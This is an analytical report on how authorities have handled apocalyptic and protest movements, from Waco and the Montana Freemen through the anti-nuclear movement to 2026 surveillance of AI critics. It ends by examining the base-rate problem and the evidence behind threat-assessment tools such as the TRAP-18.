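The Branch Davidians, led by David Koresh, lived at Mount Carmel, a communal home outside Waco, Texas. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, began investigating them in 1992 after a delivery driver reported a package of grenade casings. A judge later issued warrants to search Mount Carmel and arrest Koresh, on suspicion that he was making explosives and converting rifles into illegal machine guns. Koresh had offered, through a gun dealer, to let the ATF inspect his weapons, but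 its investigator declined. The agency planned a surprise raid with about 76 agents, partly because it feared a siege would end in mass suicide.

On 28 February 1993 a television cameraman looking for Mount Carmel asked for directions from a postman who was Koresh's brother-in-law. An undercover agent warned his commanders that Koresh knew a raid was coming, but they went ahead anyway. A Treasury Department review later criticized them for this decision and for misleading the public about it. Four agents and five Davidians died in the raid, and agents killed a sixth Davidian that afternoon as he tried to walk home to his family.

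The two sides still disagree about who fired first. Agents said shots came through the front door as they arrived, while survivors said agents fired first, possibly at the group's dogs. Bullet holes in the metal double door might have settled the question, but half of the door went missing after the siege. In 1994 a jury acquitted 11 Davidians of murder and convicted five of voluntary manslaughter, without deciding who started the shooting.

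### The 51-day siege

The FBI took over the next day. On 2 March, Koresh promised to surrender if radio stations broadcast his sermon. They did, but he then said God had told him to wait. After that, many agents understandably treated his promises as stalling.

The FBI's negotiators and tactical commanders also worked against each other. On 21 March seven people left Mount Carmel, the outcome the negotiators had been working towards. That night agents blasted recordings at the building, and people inside could reasonably conclude that those who stayed would be punished when others left. Only one more Davidian came out before the final assault.

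Jayne Docherty, who studied the negotiation transcripts, argued in a 2001 book that the FBI misunderstood what kind of conflict it was in. Its negotiators had trained to deal with hostage-takers, who usually want money, escape or publicity. Most of the adults in Mount Carmel were there because they believed God wanted them there, so the negotiators had little to offer them. Soon after the siege, the political scientist Michael Barkun argued that federal agents treated the Davidians' religion as a cover for something else, and so unknowingly played the part that Koresh's prophecy assigned to the forces of evil.

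Two Bible scholars, James Tabor and Phillip Arnold, tried to persuade Koresh with arguments from the prophecy he believed in. The Davidians believed they were living through the Fifth Seal, a passage in the Book of Revelation. As they read it, some of the faithful would die, and the rest would follow after "a little season". The February deaths seemed to fit the first part. In a radio broadcast, Tabor and Arnold argued that the little season would last much longer than a few months, so God did not intend the Davidians to die at Mount Carmel. They said Koresh should come out and explain the seals to the world, even from prison.

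On 14 April Koresh wrote that he would surrender once he had finished a manuscript on the seven seals and the two scholars had it safely. Two days later he said he had finished the first seal. The FBI's recordings include Davidians cheering at the prospect of leaving. According to Wessinger, when Attorney General Janet Reno asked whether there was a reason to keep waiting, FBI agents did not tell her about Koresh's promise to surrender.

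A survivor carried out a computer disk containing the finished chapter, which shows that Koresh was really writing. At two days per seal, the remaining six would have taken him less than two weeks. He had already broken his word once, so nobody can know whether he would have kept it after he finished.

### The fire

On the morning of 19 April, the FBI used armoured vehicles to break holes in the building and pump in tear gas. Around noon, fires broke out in at least three places. Nine people escaped. By Wessinger's count 74 died, 23 of them children, including two babies born as their mothers were dying.

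Some survivors said the vehicles must have knocked over lanterns, which the Davidians were using because the FBI had cut off their electricity. But hidden microphones had recorded people inside talking about spreading fuel. John Danforth, a former senator whom the Justice Department appointed to investigate, concluded in 2000 that Davidians had started the fire and that agents had not shot at them that day. He found that the FBI had fired a few tear-gas rounds that could start a fire, and that some officials had hidden this for six years. He ruled these rounds out as the cause because agents had fired them about four hours before the fire and away from the main building.

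Danforth's evidence about who lit the fires is strong, but it does not establish why. Wessinger thinks the Davidians probably concluded during the assault that the prophecy of their martyrdom was coming true. If so, the assault ruled out the alternative interpretation that Tabor and Arnold had offered them.

The siege at Waco also led to violence by people who had never met Koresh. Timothy McVeigh, an army veteran who had visited Waco during the siege, bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City two years to the day after the siege ended, killing 168 people. He named Waco as one of his main reasons.

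### How the Montana Freemen came out alive

In March 1996 an undercover agent lured two leaders of the Montana Freemen away from their ranch, and the FBI arrested them without firing a shot. About two dozen armed people remained at the ranch. They wanted to overthrow the federal government, which they called "Babylon", as the Davidians did.

This time the FBI consulted Barkun, Arnold, Wessinger and another scholar of religion, Jean Rosenfeld. Wessinger says they advised agents to keep the siege low-key, to use go-betweens who understood the Freemen's language, and to offer terms that let them leave without giving up their cause. Agents mostly kept their distance. Late in the standoff, Arnold spent four days with the negotiators and helped persuade a couple to leave with two young girls. The FBI did cut off the electricity, but it increased the pressure slowly.

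The FBI eventually assured the remaining Freemen that they could continue their fight in the federal courts. They came out in June and did not see this as surrendering.

The comparison is encouraging, but the two standoffs differed in more than the FBI's tactics. Nobody had died when the Montana standoff began, so the Freemen did not expect murder charges and the agents were not mourning colleagues. The most important leaders were already in jail, and no one at the ranch claimed to be a messiah. With only two cases, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered.

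### Were some groups dangerous already?

Danforth blamed the deaths on Koresh and some of his followers, and there is evidence that the group was dangerous before the raid. In 1987 Koresh and seven armed followers had a gunfight with a rival for control of Mount Carmel. Former members accused Koresh of sexually abusing girls, and one told Congress in 1995 that he had abused her when she was ten. At the 1994 trial, government experts testified that they had found more than 40 illegal machine guns in the ruins.

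All this was a reason to investigate and arrest Koresh, but it doesn't show that a raid was the best way to arrest him. After the 1987 gunfight, sheriff's deputies arrested him and his followers without violence. A jury acquitted the followers and could not reach a verdict on Koresh.

Aum Shinrikyo is a better example for critics of the spiral theory, because its members were murdering people years before police planned to raid it. Wessinger accepts the point and warns scholars against giving any group a "clean bill of health".

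Officials can also start an escalation without sending police. In *Moral Panics and Anti-Cult Terrorism in Western Europe* (2000), Introvigne describes how French and Belgian parliamentary reports, written after the Solar Temple deaths, listed dozens of groups as dangerous or possibly dangerous, including Quakers and Baha'is. People later bombed the Paris premises of two religious movements. Introvigne thinks such reports can provoke violence against the groups they name and violence by those groups, and he wants police to concentrate on the small minority that is violent. But the bombers' motives are unclear, so the reports are only a possible cause of the bombings.

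### Does repression raise or lower later violence?

Criminologists have tested two predictions about how harsher measures by the authorities affect violence. Deterrence theory predicts that they reduce it by making it riskier, while backlash theory predicts that they increase it by angering people who might otherwise have stayed out of the fight.

In 2009 Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against republican militants in Northern Ireland between 1969 and 1992, and estimated how each changed the risk of another attack. Overall, they found more support for the view that such measures provoke violence than for the view that they deter it. Only Operation Motorman, a huge military deployment in 1972, was followed by a clear decline in risk.

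Dugan and Erica Chenoweth studied Israeli government actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004. Repressive actions were either unrelated to later attacks or followed by more of them, while conciliatory actions were generally followed by fewer. In 2017, James Piazza compared nine kinds of repression in 149 countries. Those that closed off peaceful dissent were associated with more domestic terrorism, while those meant to make terrorism harder or riskier had no detectable effect.

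Governments tend to crack down when they expect trouble, so some of the violence that followed crackdowns might have happened anyway. The Northern Irish and Israeli studies also concern armed organizations with many supporters, who could replace arrested members. A lone attacker has nobody to replace him, so arresting him probably prevents violence. The results are mainly evidence against measures that affect a whole community.

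### How officials have treated critics of AI

No group worried about AI has faced a siege. A siege might confirm a suspicion that the government protects AI companies from their critics. Surveillance of lawful protesters, which has already begun, could do the same. But a siege would not confirm such a group's forecast the way the Waco siege confirmed Koresh's, because belief in AI doom includes no prediction about the police.

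A police intelligence centre in Philadelphia was monitoring critics of AI before the attacks of April 2026. In December 2025 it told other agencies that extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) reports that the centre admitted having no specific information about local plans. Its evidence included a Facebook meme, references to *Dune*, and someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres. It also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity", meaning protest and speech that the US Constitution protects, as a sign of risk.

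Other agencies have similar concerns. Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows* describes more than 1,000 pages of reports that Wired obtained from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and local intelligence centres. Tom's Hardware reports that a New York bureau predicted AI could cause protests that "devolve into civil unrest" within five years.

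In June 2026 senior Republicans in Congress asked the administration to look into Chinese influence on opposition to data centres, but Republicans led 55% of that opposition, according to *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* (Collins, 2026). In September President Trump wrote that people who say AI will destroy the world are "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause".

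Two days after Trump's first such post, the Justice Department warned that anyone furthering a foreign power's goals in public, even at a demonstration, might have to register with the government or face prosecution. In *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”*, Klippenstein (2026) interprets this as a threat to AI protesters, but the notice did not name any protests. The law normally covers people who act at a foreign power's request or under its control, so it would not normally apply to a resident worried about her water bill.

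Some companies want more protection too. In August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, says this would let companies and federal police share more information about citizens. Unnamed sources told him it would mainly increase surveillance of critics. It could also help protect services that depend on AI. Krištopaitytė (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing a system to track anti-AI activists. Keeping records of who attends lawful protests would be much harder to justify than looking for threats against staff, which is ordinary security.

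Police have also responded to specific acts. On 19 November, they arrested four people for blocking the entrance to Anthropic's headquarters, while the rest of the more than 100 protesters could carry on, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). In South Korea, police raided the home of a man who had threatened, in a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, to blow up the same building. Digital Journal's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he was apparently joking out of frustration with Claude's answers. Police had reason to check on a threat against a named building, but a visit might have been enough, without a raid.

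### Lubrano's proposal

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, proposes a response with four parts in *A Silent Escalation* (2026):

- Researchers should build a global database of anti-technology attacks and correct old records. Many of these list Ted Kaczynski as an environmentalist, for example.
- Operators of power grids and data centres should make sure that one attack can't shut down a whole system.
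- Companies, universities and governments should share intelligence to protect executives and researchers.
- Governments should break up violent networks while listening to lawful critics, including those who fear extinction.

Lubrano warns that treating anti-technology views as a security threat "only amplifies the narratives of the most radical factions". Abrams agrees and wants intelligence agencies to look only for signs that someone intends violence.

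Two parts of Lubrano's argument are weaker. He says anti-technology violence has been quietly escalating for years, but also that nobody has a full count of the attacks, so the trend is uncertain. He places the attack on Sam Altman's home alongside sabotage by European anarchists, but the extremists he describes want to eradicate technology, while many people who fear extinction want only to stop or delay the most powerful AI.

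### The case for watching more closely

The best argument for closer monitoring is that the man accused of attacking Altman's home had, months earlier, asked about violence on a public chat server and hinted to journalists at killing executives. Reading public posts is also far less intrusive than tapping phones. Some people online suggested that such an attack "should be a nightly occurrence", and Lubrano worries about imitators. Police in Japan paid too little attention to Aum before it killed many people.

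This is a good argument for following up threats, but not for watching everyone who opposes AI. The accused man's remark about executives was a much better reason for concern than the name he used, Butlerian Jihad, which comes from *Dune*. The Philadelphia centre's interest in the novel might have led police to him, but also to many harmless fans.

Broad surveillance could also deprive the police of their best informants. Stop AI's members called the police about Sam Kirchner because they thought he might hurt someone. They might have hesitated if they had expected the police to treat the whole group as suspects.

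## Why did the anti-nuclear movement stay largely nonviolent?

Like most of Stop AI's members, millions of people during the Cold War feared a catastrophe that other people were preparing and still refused to use violence. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich and his colleague John Doble reported in 1984 that 38% of Americans, and half of those under 30, thought all-out nuclear war was likely within ten years. They could name the presidents, generals and companies they blamed, but hardly any of them attacked anyone. The anti-nuclear movement is the closest any movement comes to a test of what people do when they think others are about to destroy civilization.

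### Weapons and power plants

The campaign against nuclear weapons had mass support. In Japan, 32 million people signed a petition in the 1950s, according to the journal Japan Focus's introduction to Wittner's *The Power of Protest* (2004). On 12 June 1982, about a million people marched to Central Park in New York to support a "Freeze", a proposed treaty that would stop the United States and the Soviet Union from testing, developing and deploying more nuclear weapons. Polls in the 1980s found that 70% to 80% of Americans supported a freeze. In England, women camped from 1981 outside the Greenham Common air base, which was due to receive American cruise missiles, and about 30,000 women joined hands around it in December 1982. The protesters there often cut the fence and went to jail, but they did not attack the soldiers inside.

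Apocalyptic language did not make these campaigns violent. *Cold War, apocalypse and peaceful atoms* (Nehring, 2004) compares the British and West German movements of the late 1950s and early 1960s. West Germans, who lived on the front line of the Cold War and remembered the destruction of their cities, thought the danger more imminent and described it in more catastrophic terms. Their movement was still as peaceful as the British one.

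Many of these early campaigners welcomed nuclear power as a peaceful use of the atom, and mass opposition to power plants came later. In the spring of 1977, about 2,000 people organized by the Clamshell Alliance occupied the site of a planned nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Police arrested 1,414 of them, and the state held many in National Guard armouries for almost two weeks.

The movements against nuclear weapons and nuclear power shared members and methods, but protests against power plants turned violent more often. A plant site has police guarding it and a fence that protesters can storm, and each month of construction makes the plant harder to stop.

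### Lemóniz, Superphénix and the West German sites

The deadliest exception was in the Basque Country of northern Spain, where the company Iberduero was building a plant at Lemóniz. Residents opposed it with petitions, legal complaints and marches. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, they collected 150,000 signatures in 1976, and more than 150,000 people marched in Bilbao the next year.

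ETA, an armed group fighting for Basque independence, then took up the cause. In March 1978, five days after another huge march, it bombed the plant and killed two workers. ETA had given a warning that the authorities ignored, according to WISE's *25 Years ago*. In 1981 ETA kidnapped the chief engineer, José María Ryan, demanded that Iberduero demolish the plant within a week, and killed him when the deadline passed. It killed the project's director, Ángel Pascual, in May 1982.

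*Lemoniz Nuclear Power Plant*, an entry in the local encyclopedia Auñamendi Eusko Entziklopedia, says that ETA's involvement split the movement, as some people gave up protesting and others came to favour violence. Ryan's murder also provoked the first general strike against ETA.

ETA got what it wanted when Iberduero suspended work on Lemóniz after Ryan's death, and nobody ever finished the plant. But the plant might have failed anyway, because public opposition was huge and the central government's support was weakening. In 1984 Spain also halted unfinished reactors at two other sites, where ETA had killed nobody. ETA is poor evidence about fear of catastrophe. Its goal was an independent state, as Armstrong notes in a paper on Ryan's murder, and it had been killing people for a decade before it bombed the plant.

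In January 1982 someone fired rockets at Superphénix, a reactor under construction in eastern France. Nobody was hurt. According to Multinational Monitor's *French Nuclear Reactor Hit by Protest Missiles* (1982), an anonymous caller said the attacker was a "pacifist-ecologist" who had taken precautions. In 2003 Chaïm Nissim, a former Green member of Geneva's parliament, admitted taking part and said he had obtained the weapon through armed left-wing groups.

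At an earlier protest at the same site, in July 1977, about 60,000 demonstrators faced 5,000 gendarmes, who fired 2,500 stun grenades. One protester, Vital Michalon, died and about 100 people were injured, according to Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Memento Malville*.

In West Germany, protesters fought police at the building sites of Brokdorf in 1976 and Grohnde in 1977. Some of the most militant belonged to the KBW, a small Maoist party. In *Militanz und Gewalt in Bewegung*, Janus links the more radical protest at Grohnde to a feeling of defeat after Brokdorf. Armed left-wing groups mentioned nuclear power among their reasons for killing a state minister in 1981 and a Siemens executive in 1986.

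### The Litton bombing and the Washington Monument

In October 1982 a bomb exploded at a Toronto factory where Litton Systems made guidance equipment for cruise missiles. Fifth Estate's *Direct Action Bombs Litton* (1983) reports that seven people were injured, while Godfrey, writing almost 40 years later, counts 11: five workers, three police officers and three passing motorists.

The bombers belonged to Direct Action, a small anarchist group from western Canada. Their statement is the closest thing in this history to an argument that the threat of extinction justifies violence. They wrote that civilization was heading "toward extinction—either by war or ecological destruction", and that widespread sabotage could slow "the clock of death". They regretted the injuries but not the bombing. But nuclear war was only part of their cause. They also blamed patriarchy, racism and imperialism, and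 had already bombed a power project unrelated to nuclear weapons.

Other people at Litton had the same fear but acted nonviolently. The Peace Calendar reported that protesters on trial for nonviolent actions there told the court about their children's nightmares of dying in a nuclear war. The Cruise Missile Conversion Project, a local group that wanted the factory to make civilian goods, handed leaflets to workers there every two weeks. The group condemned the bombing, but fewer workers would take its leaflets afterwards.

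Norman Mayer, a lone protester, came closer to acting solely from fear of nuclear war. In December 1982 the 66-year-old, who had spent months picketing the White House, parked a van at the Washington Monument and falsely claimed it was full of explosives. He demanded a national debate on nuclear weapons. He let the people trapped inside the monument leave, and police shot him dead when he drove off about ten hours after the siege began.

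### The Plowshares groups

Plowshares activists damaged weapons but tried not to hurt anyone. In September 1980 the Jesuit priest Daniel Berrigan, his brother Philip and six others walked into a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania. They hammered on the nose cones of nuclear missiles, poured blood on documents, and prayed until the police came. Small groups have carried out dozens of similar actions since, and some members have spent years in prison.

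They are radicals, not terrorists, on the action pyramid. They were also present throughout, so they could see who was nearby and stop if necessary. Direct Action's members left before their bomb exploded and had to rely on security guards to clear the building.

Some pacifists still objected to Plowshares actions because they involved secrecy and might frighten a guard into shooting. Others reasonably feared that breaking things would lead to hurting people, but in more than 40 years no Plowshares group is known to have gone on to attack anyone. The activists' religious commitment to nonviolence probably explains this better than their limiting themselves to property damage.

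### Pacifism and training

Quakers and other pacifists had spent decades developing methods of nonviolent protest, and civil rights campaigners had shown that these could work. This helps explain why the organizers chose nonviolence, but not why so many others accepted their rules, since most of the million marchers in New York were probably not pacifists.

The movement stayed largely nonviolent partly because it trained its protesters. Everyone who wanted to occupy the Seabrook site had to attend a session where people practised staying calm while others played angry police or bystanders. Each person also had to join an affinity group, a team of roughly 10 to 20 people who looked after one another. Epstein, a historian who joined a similar campaign against a weapons laboratory in California, describes how these groups decided by consensus. One determined objector could therefore stop a reckless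 plan.

Members of anti-nuclear affinity groups kept their jobs and families, and each group sent a delegate to meetings with the others. They kept these outside ties even though they were close and shared a frightening belief, which can look like the start of encapsulation. Organizing in affinity groups does not guarantee nonviolence, because the practice began among Spanish anarchists, some of whom used guns.

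The training may also have seemed more effective than it was, because people who wanted to fight the police had little reason to sign up for it. It also could not reach outsiders. The Conversion Project's handbook covered nonviolence, consensus and affinity groups, but Direct Action's members came from the other side of Canada.

The Clamshell Alliance also split. In 1978 its leaders accepted a legal rally instead of another occupation, and members who wanted to cut the fence formed their own group. The following year they tried to force their way through it, and police drove them back with clubs and tear gas. Even these militants were not trying to hurt the people building the plant.

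### Size, access to politics and success

A mass movement has a lot to lose from violence, and its members can openly oppose it, as Basque strikers did after Ryan's murder. But size alone doesn't keep a movement peaceful. ETA killed people even though the marches against Lemóniz were among the largest anti-nuclear protests anywhere.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that access to politics kept protest peaceful. Kriesi, Koopmans and colleagues collected newspaper reports of protests of all kinds in four countries between 1975 and 1989 for *New social movements and political opportunities in Western Europe* (1992). They considered France the most closed of the four and expected protest there to be more disruptive. Street protests drew similar numbers in all four countries, at 216,000 to 237,000 people per million inhabitants over the 15 years. But petitions drew only 24,000 per million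 in France, compared with 304,000 in the Netherlands. French protesters apparently saw little point in petitioning, which fits the bitterness of the conflict over Superphénix.

Differences between countries cannot explain the rest, because protests also varied within countries. In West Germany, protesters fought the police at Brokdorf, but at Wyhl in 1975 farmers and students occupied a building site for months, mostly peacefully, and the reactor was never built. Karapin, in *Protest Politics in Germany*, compares nine conflicts and concludes that how protesters, politicians and officials dealt with one another mattered more than political institutions. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, also finds the theory of political opportunities too simple to explain the differences between the American, French and West German movements.

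The other exceptions fit the theory even less well. Canada was an open democracy when Direct Action bombed Litton. ETA killed Pascual while local people were gaining control over the Lemóniz plant. The killing came on the day a Basque public company was officially created to take over the plant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Spanish nuclear power plant short-circuited by Basque terrorists*.

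Some channels that looked open to the movement brought no results. In September 1983 a Canadian judge allowed peace groups and unions to challenge cruise missile tests in court. Pendergrast (1983), in *Cruise suit over first hurdle*, called the ruling a major victory. The Supreme Court dismissed the case two years later because nobody could prove that the tests would make war more likely.

Wittner argues that the movement won a great deal. President Kennedy's science adviser gave two peace groups most of the credit for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles that the women at Greenham Common had opposed. Wittner's quotations from officials are good evidence that those officials worried about public opinion. It is harder to show that protest caused the treaties, because dangerous moments in the Cold War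 also gave governments reasons to negotiate.

In November 1983, cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common despite some of the largest demonstrations in European history. Campaigners had failed in their most urgent aim, and the treaty that removed the missiles, whoever deserves credit for it, was four years away. If visible success had kept them peaceful, violence should have increased then, but no wave of attacks followed. Smaller gains, such as winning most of the 1982 state referendums on a nuclear freeze, may have helped Americans stay hopeful.

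### Fear of making things worse

An attack on a working reactor might release radiation, and one on a missile base might start the war that protesters feared. These risks are a plausible reason for restraint, but there is little direct evidence that they stopped anyone. The Press' *Russian rockets hit plant* (1982) reported that the attackers at Superphénix struck before the reactor contained any nuclear fuel, so a leak was impossible. They may have chosen that time for safety, or just to stop the plant before it opened.

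Violence also contradicted the movement's message. People who objected to nuclear weapons because the weapons would kill civilians could not easily justify killing civilians themselves. Direct Action's apology for the injuries suggests that even its members felt this difficulty.

All the attackers in these cases except Mayer belonged to, or got help from, groups that already accepted violence for another cause. These links explain the exceptions better than the strength of anyone's fear does. Militant involvement wasn't enough to cause violence, since many protests that militants joined stayed peaceful, but the pattern suggests that the main danger came from militant groups close to the movement.

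### How do AI campaigns compare?

Campaigns about AI are far smaller than the anti-nuclear movement was. Two people attended the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, in 2023. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands signed up within days in September 2026, but signing up is much easier than marching. About 1,000 people marched through London for a pause that November, roughly a thousandth of the crowd in New York in 1982. In October, protesters in 50 American cities called for a freeze on AI development, but only about two dozen gathered outside OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026).

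A single attack can dominate what the public knows about a small movement, though small movements aren't necessarily more violent. A small movement also has fewer experienced members to teach newcomers. If 20,000 people joined in a week and each trainer could teach 20 people a day, 100 trainers would need ten days without a break to teach them all.

Most of the organizations are also very new. Irreplaceable, which organized the October protests, began only in August. But the Clamshell Alliance was less than a year old when it occupied Seabrook, and it learned its methods from older groups. Irreplaceable's founders come from the climate movement, civil rights organizations and labour unions, so they may be able to learn from older groups too. In December, Extinction Rebellion, which has long experience of nonviolent protest, led a London march with Pull The Plug, a new group that also describes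 itself as nonviolent.

The biggest difference may be how people join. Someone who wanted to occupy Seabrook had to spend hours in training with other people, who would probably have noticed if he seemed desperate. Anyone can join a public chat server in a minute and never meet another member. The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home posted on one for two years without attending an event. Mandatory training would not have reached him unless he had wanted to do more than post.

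AI groups have weaker religious and pacifist roots than the anti-nuclear movement, and their bans on violence seem to depend more on ordinary morality and the belief that violence would fail. They have open political channels but nothing yet comparable to the 1963 test ban treaty. Fear of making things worse should also restrain them less, because damaging a laboratory could not directly set off the catastrophe, though it might drive the work into secrecy.

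The anti-nuclear record suggests that local fights over data centres deserve more concern than fear of extinction does. Like nuclear plants, data centres have fences and construction schedules, and their neighbours may feel that time is running out. The closest equivalents of ETA and Direct Action are the anarchist saboteurs Mauro Lubrano describes, who already attack technology for reasons of their own. PauseAI and Stop AI have no known ties to the saboteurs.

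## Can the few dangerous people be identified in advance?

At Seabrook, trainers met everyone who wanted to join the occupation. Most people who worry about AI never go through a meeting like that, so police or companies may be tempted to screen them in bulk, for example by searching their posts. This would mostly pick out harmless people, as simple arithmetic shows.

### The base-rate problem

These numbers are invented. Suppose a million people are worried about AI and 10 of them will attack someone. Suppose also that a test flags 90% of the attackers and only 5% of everyone else. It would find nine of the 10 attackers, but it would also flag about 50,000 harmless people. About one flagged person in 5,600 would be dangerous.

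The problem is the low base rate of one attacker per 100,000 people. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of harmless people instead of 5%, it would still flag 10,000 of them in a population of a million. For half the flagged people to be dangerous, it could wrongly flag only nine people in that million.

A flagged person is much more likely to be dangerous if assessors start with reported threats instead of beliefs. Suppose friends and moderators report 1,000 of the million people for saying something threatening, and five of the 10 future attackers are among them. One in 200 of the reported people would then be dangerous, before any test. The same test would flag four or five of those attackers and about 50 other people, so about one flagged person in 12 would be dangerous. Police can talk to 55 people, but they would still miss the five attackers whom nobody reported.

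A demographic profile would not help them find those five. The FBI studied 52 lone attackers who struck in the United States between 1972 and 2015. All were men, but they ranged in age from 15 to 88, according to HSToday. John Wyman, who led the FBI unit that did the study, told UPI (2019) that "there's no checklist or scoresheet" for deciding whether someone is a threat.

### How threat assessment works

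Threat assessment means judging from behaviour whether a particular person is moving towards violence. Its purpose, according to the U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023), is to find and help people who may pose a risk, not to predict who will become violent.

Imagine a student tells a friend that an AI executive "won't see Christmas". The process begins when the friend reports this to the university or the police. The assessors then try to find out what the student said, whether he has a weapon or has looked for the executive's address, and whether he has recently lost a job or become ill. They talk to him and to people who know him.

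Next they judge whether the remark was a joke, a sign of distress or a real intention. They then try to reduce the danger, perhaps by arranging treatment, asking his parents to lock up a gun, or warning the executive. If he has committed a crime, police may arrest him. The assessors review the case from time to time because his circumstances may change.

Allely and Wicks, in *The Feasibility and Utility of The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18)*, say that assessors should make a plan for managing the case whatever they conclude about the risk. This makes success hard to measure, because professionals usually don't learn whether the person would have attacked without intervention (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020, *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*).

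### Meloy's warning behaviours

The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy developed the TRAP-18, a list of 18 indicators for assessing people who might commit terrorism. Eight are warning behaviours, which tend to appear shortly before an attack.

| Warning behaviour | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Researching, planning or preparing an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause that harms work and relationships |
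| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or as similar to earlier attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack |
| Energy burst | A rise in activity connected with the target |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to do harm |
| Last resort | Believing that violence is the only option left and cannot wait |
| Directly communicated threat | Threatening the target or the police beforehand |

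The other ten are longer-term characteristics: a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, rejection by a group, dependence on online contacts, career failure, increasingly absolute thinking, lack of a lasting sexual relationship, mental disorder, past criminal violence, and inventiveness in planning.

Assessors mark each indicator as present, absent or unknown, but do not add them up into a score. Guldimann and Meloy compare the system to storm alerts. If a person shows a cluster of long-term characteristics, assessors should monitor the case. A single warning behaviour is enough for them to act, usually by interviewing the person or the family.

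Belief in AI doom is not one of the 18 indicators. It would count towards the one about ideology only if the person used it to justify violence. Saying that time is running out counts as "last resort" behaviour only if the person also believes that nothing but violence can help.

### Does the TRAP-18 pick out attackers?

Meloy and Paul Gill applied the TRAP-18 to 111 lone-actor terrorists in 2016 and found that 70% had at least half the indicators. The list therefore describes attackers fairly well, but the study had no comparison group of non-terrorists.

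A 2019 study by Meloy and colleagues compared 33 attackers with 23 people who had worried the authorities but attacked nobody. Pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort were all more common among the attackers. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, which Meloy co-wrote, says that professionals treat a cluster of these four as a sign of high or imminent risk.

Most of the people who did not attack had made a direct threat, compared with 18% of the attackers. This may be partly because direct threats often bring people to the authorities' attention. Threats are still not safe to ignore, but the absence of one is not reassuring.

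In an independent study, Challacombe and Lucas looked at 58 "sovereign citizens", Americans who reject the government's authority. Thirty had committed violent or dangerous acts and 28 had committed nonviolent crimes. The TRAP-18 classified 76% of them correctly and misclassified 14 people. In a population where almost nobody is violent, errors at that rate would produce a very large number of false alarms.

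*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough review. It pooled four studies of the TRAP-18, with 238 people in total, and found a correlation of .62 between the number of indicators and violence. Well-established tools for predicting ordinary reoffending and violence have lower correlations, roughly .30 to .48, and the reviewers suspect that small or biased samples inflated the TRAP-18 result. The correlations in the four studies ranged from .21 to .82, and in the study with the highest, only two of the 44 people had committed extremist violence.

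All four studies were also retrospective, and a researcher who already knows that a man attacked someone may read more into his old messages. To test prediction properly, assessors would have to rate people first and then wait to see who became violent. None of the 20 studies the reviewers found on the TRAP-18 and five similar tools did this. Nor did any of them report separate rates of missed attackers and false alarms from a comparison of attackers with non-attackers.

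In a study of jihadist lone actors by Brugh, Desmarais and Simons-Rudolph, assessors following the TRAP-18's guidance would have taken no action on three known terrorists. On average, the researchers had to leave half the indicators unscored because they lacked the necessary public information. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to find attackers by reading online posts, which rarely show whether someone has lost a job or bought a weapon.

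Assessors may also disagree with one another. Two researchers using a different tool, the ERG22+, rated 50 cases almost identically (.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). When 33 trained practitioners used it to rate two cases, their agreement was only .47 and .59.

Meloy, who earns money from the TRAP-18 and co-wrote many of the studies of it, says in Justice Trends' *Mitigating the threat of targeted violence* that it is the most scientifically validated tool of its kind and estimates risk accurately. It may well be the most validated, because rival tools have hardly been studied, but the evidence does not establish that its estimates are accurate. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues recommend using such tools as checklists to help professionals plan support, but not as the only basis for a security decision.

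### How often do attackers tell someone?

Leakage is especially useful because it can bring a would-be attacker to someone's attention. Estimates of how common it is differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. The table compares four studies. The FBI figure comes from Good Morning America's *FBI stresses prevention, says offenders are 'rarely completely isolated'*, and RUSI (2016) is from a British security think tank.

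| Study | People studied | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 52 lone attackers | Somebody knew of the research, planning or preparation | 25% |
| RUSI | Lone-actor terrorists | Revealed extreme views or an intention to act | 46% |
| Gill, Horgan and Deckert | 119 lone actors | Family or friends knew of the intention | 64% |
| U.S. Secret Service | 180 mass attackers | Made threats or other worrying communications | 66% |

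The Secret Service study is the least relevant to AI. It covers attacks in the United States from 2016 to 2020 that injured or killed at least three people, and only a quarter of the attackers held hateful, conspiratorial or similar beliefs. But it gives the most detail about what attackers said. Only 41 of the 180 had threatened the person or group they later attacked. Of those 41, 16 said where they would attack and 14 said when.

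The Secret Service advises people not to wait for a specific threat. According to the family's lawyers, a mother in Texas called the police in 2019 because she thought her 21-year-old son was too immature to have the rifle he had bought. She said he had made no threats, and the officer told her that he owned the gun legally. Weeks later he killed 23 people at a shop in El Paso.

Acting on such calls would sometimes save lives, but many other parents presumably worry about a son with a gun. The leakage studies have no comparison group either, so they can't show how many harmless people say equally alarming things. Reporting vaguer remarks would bring the process closer to screening everybody.

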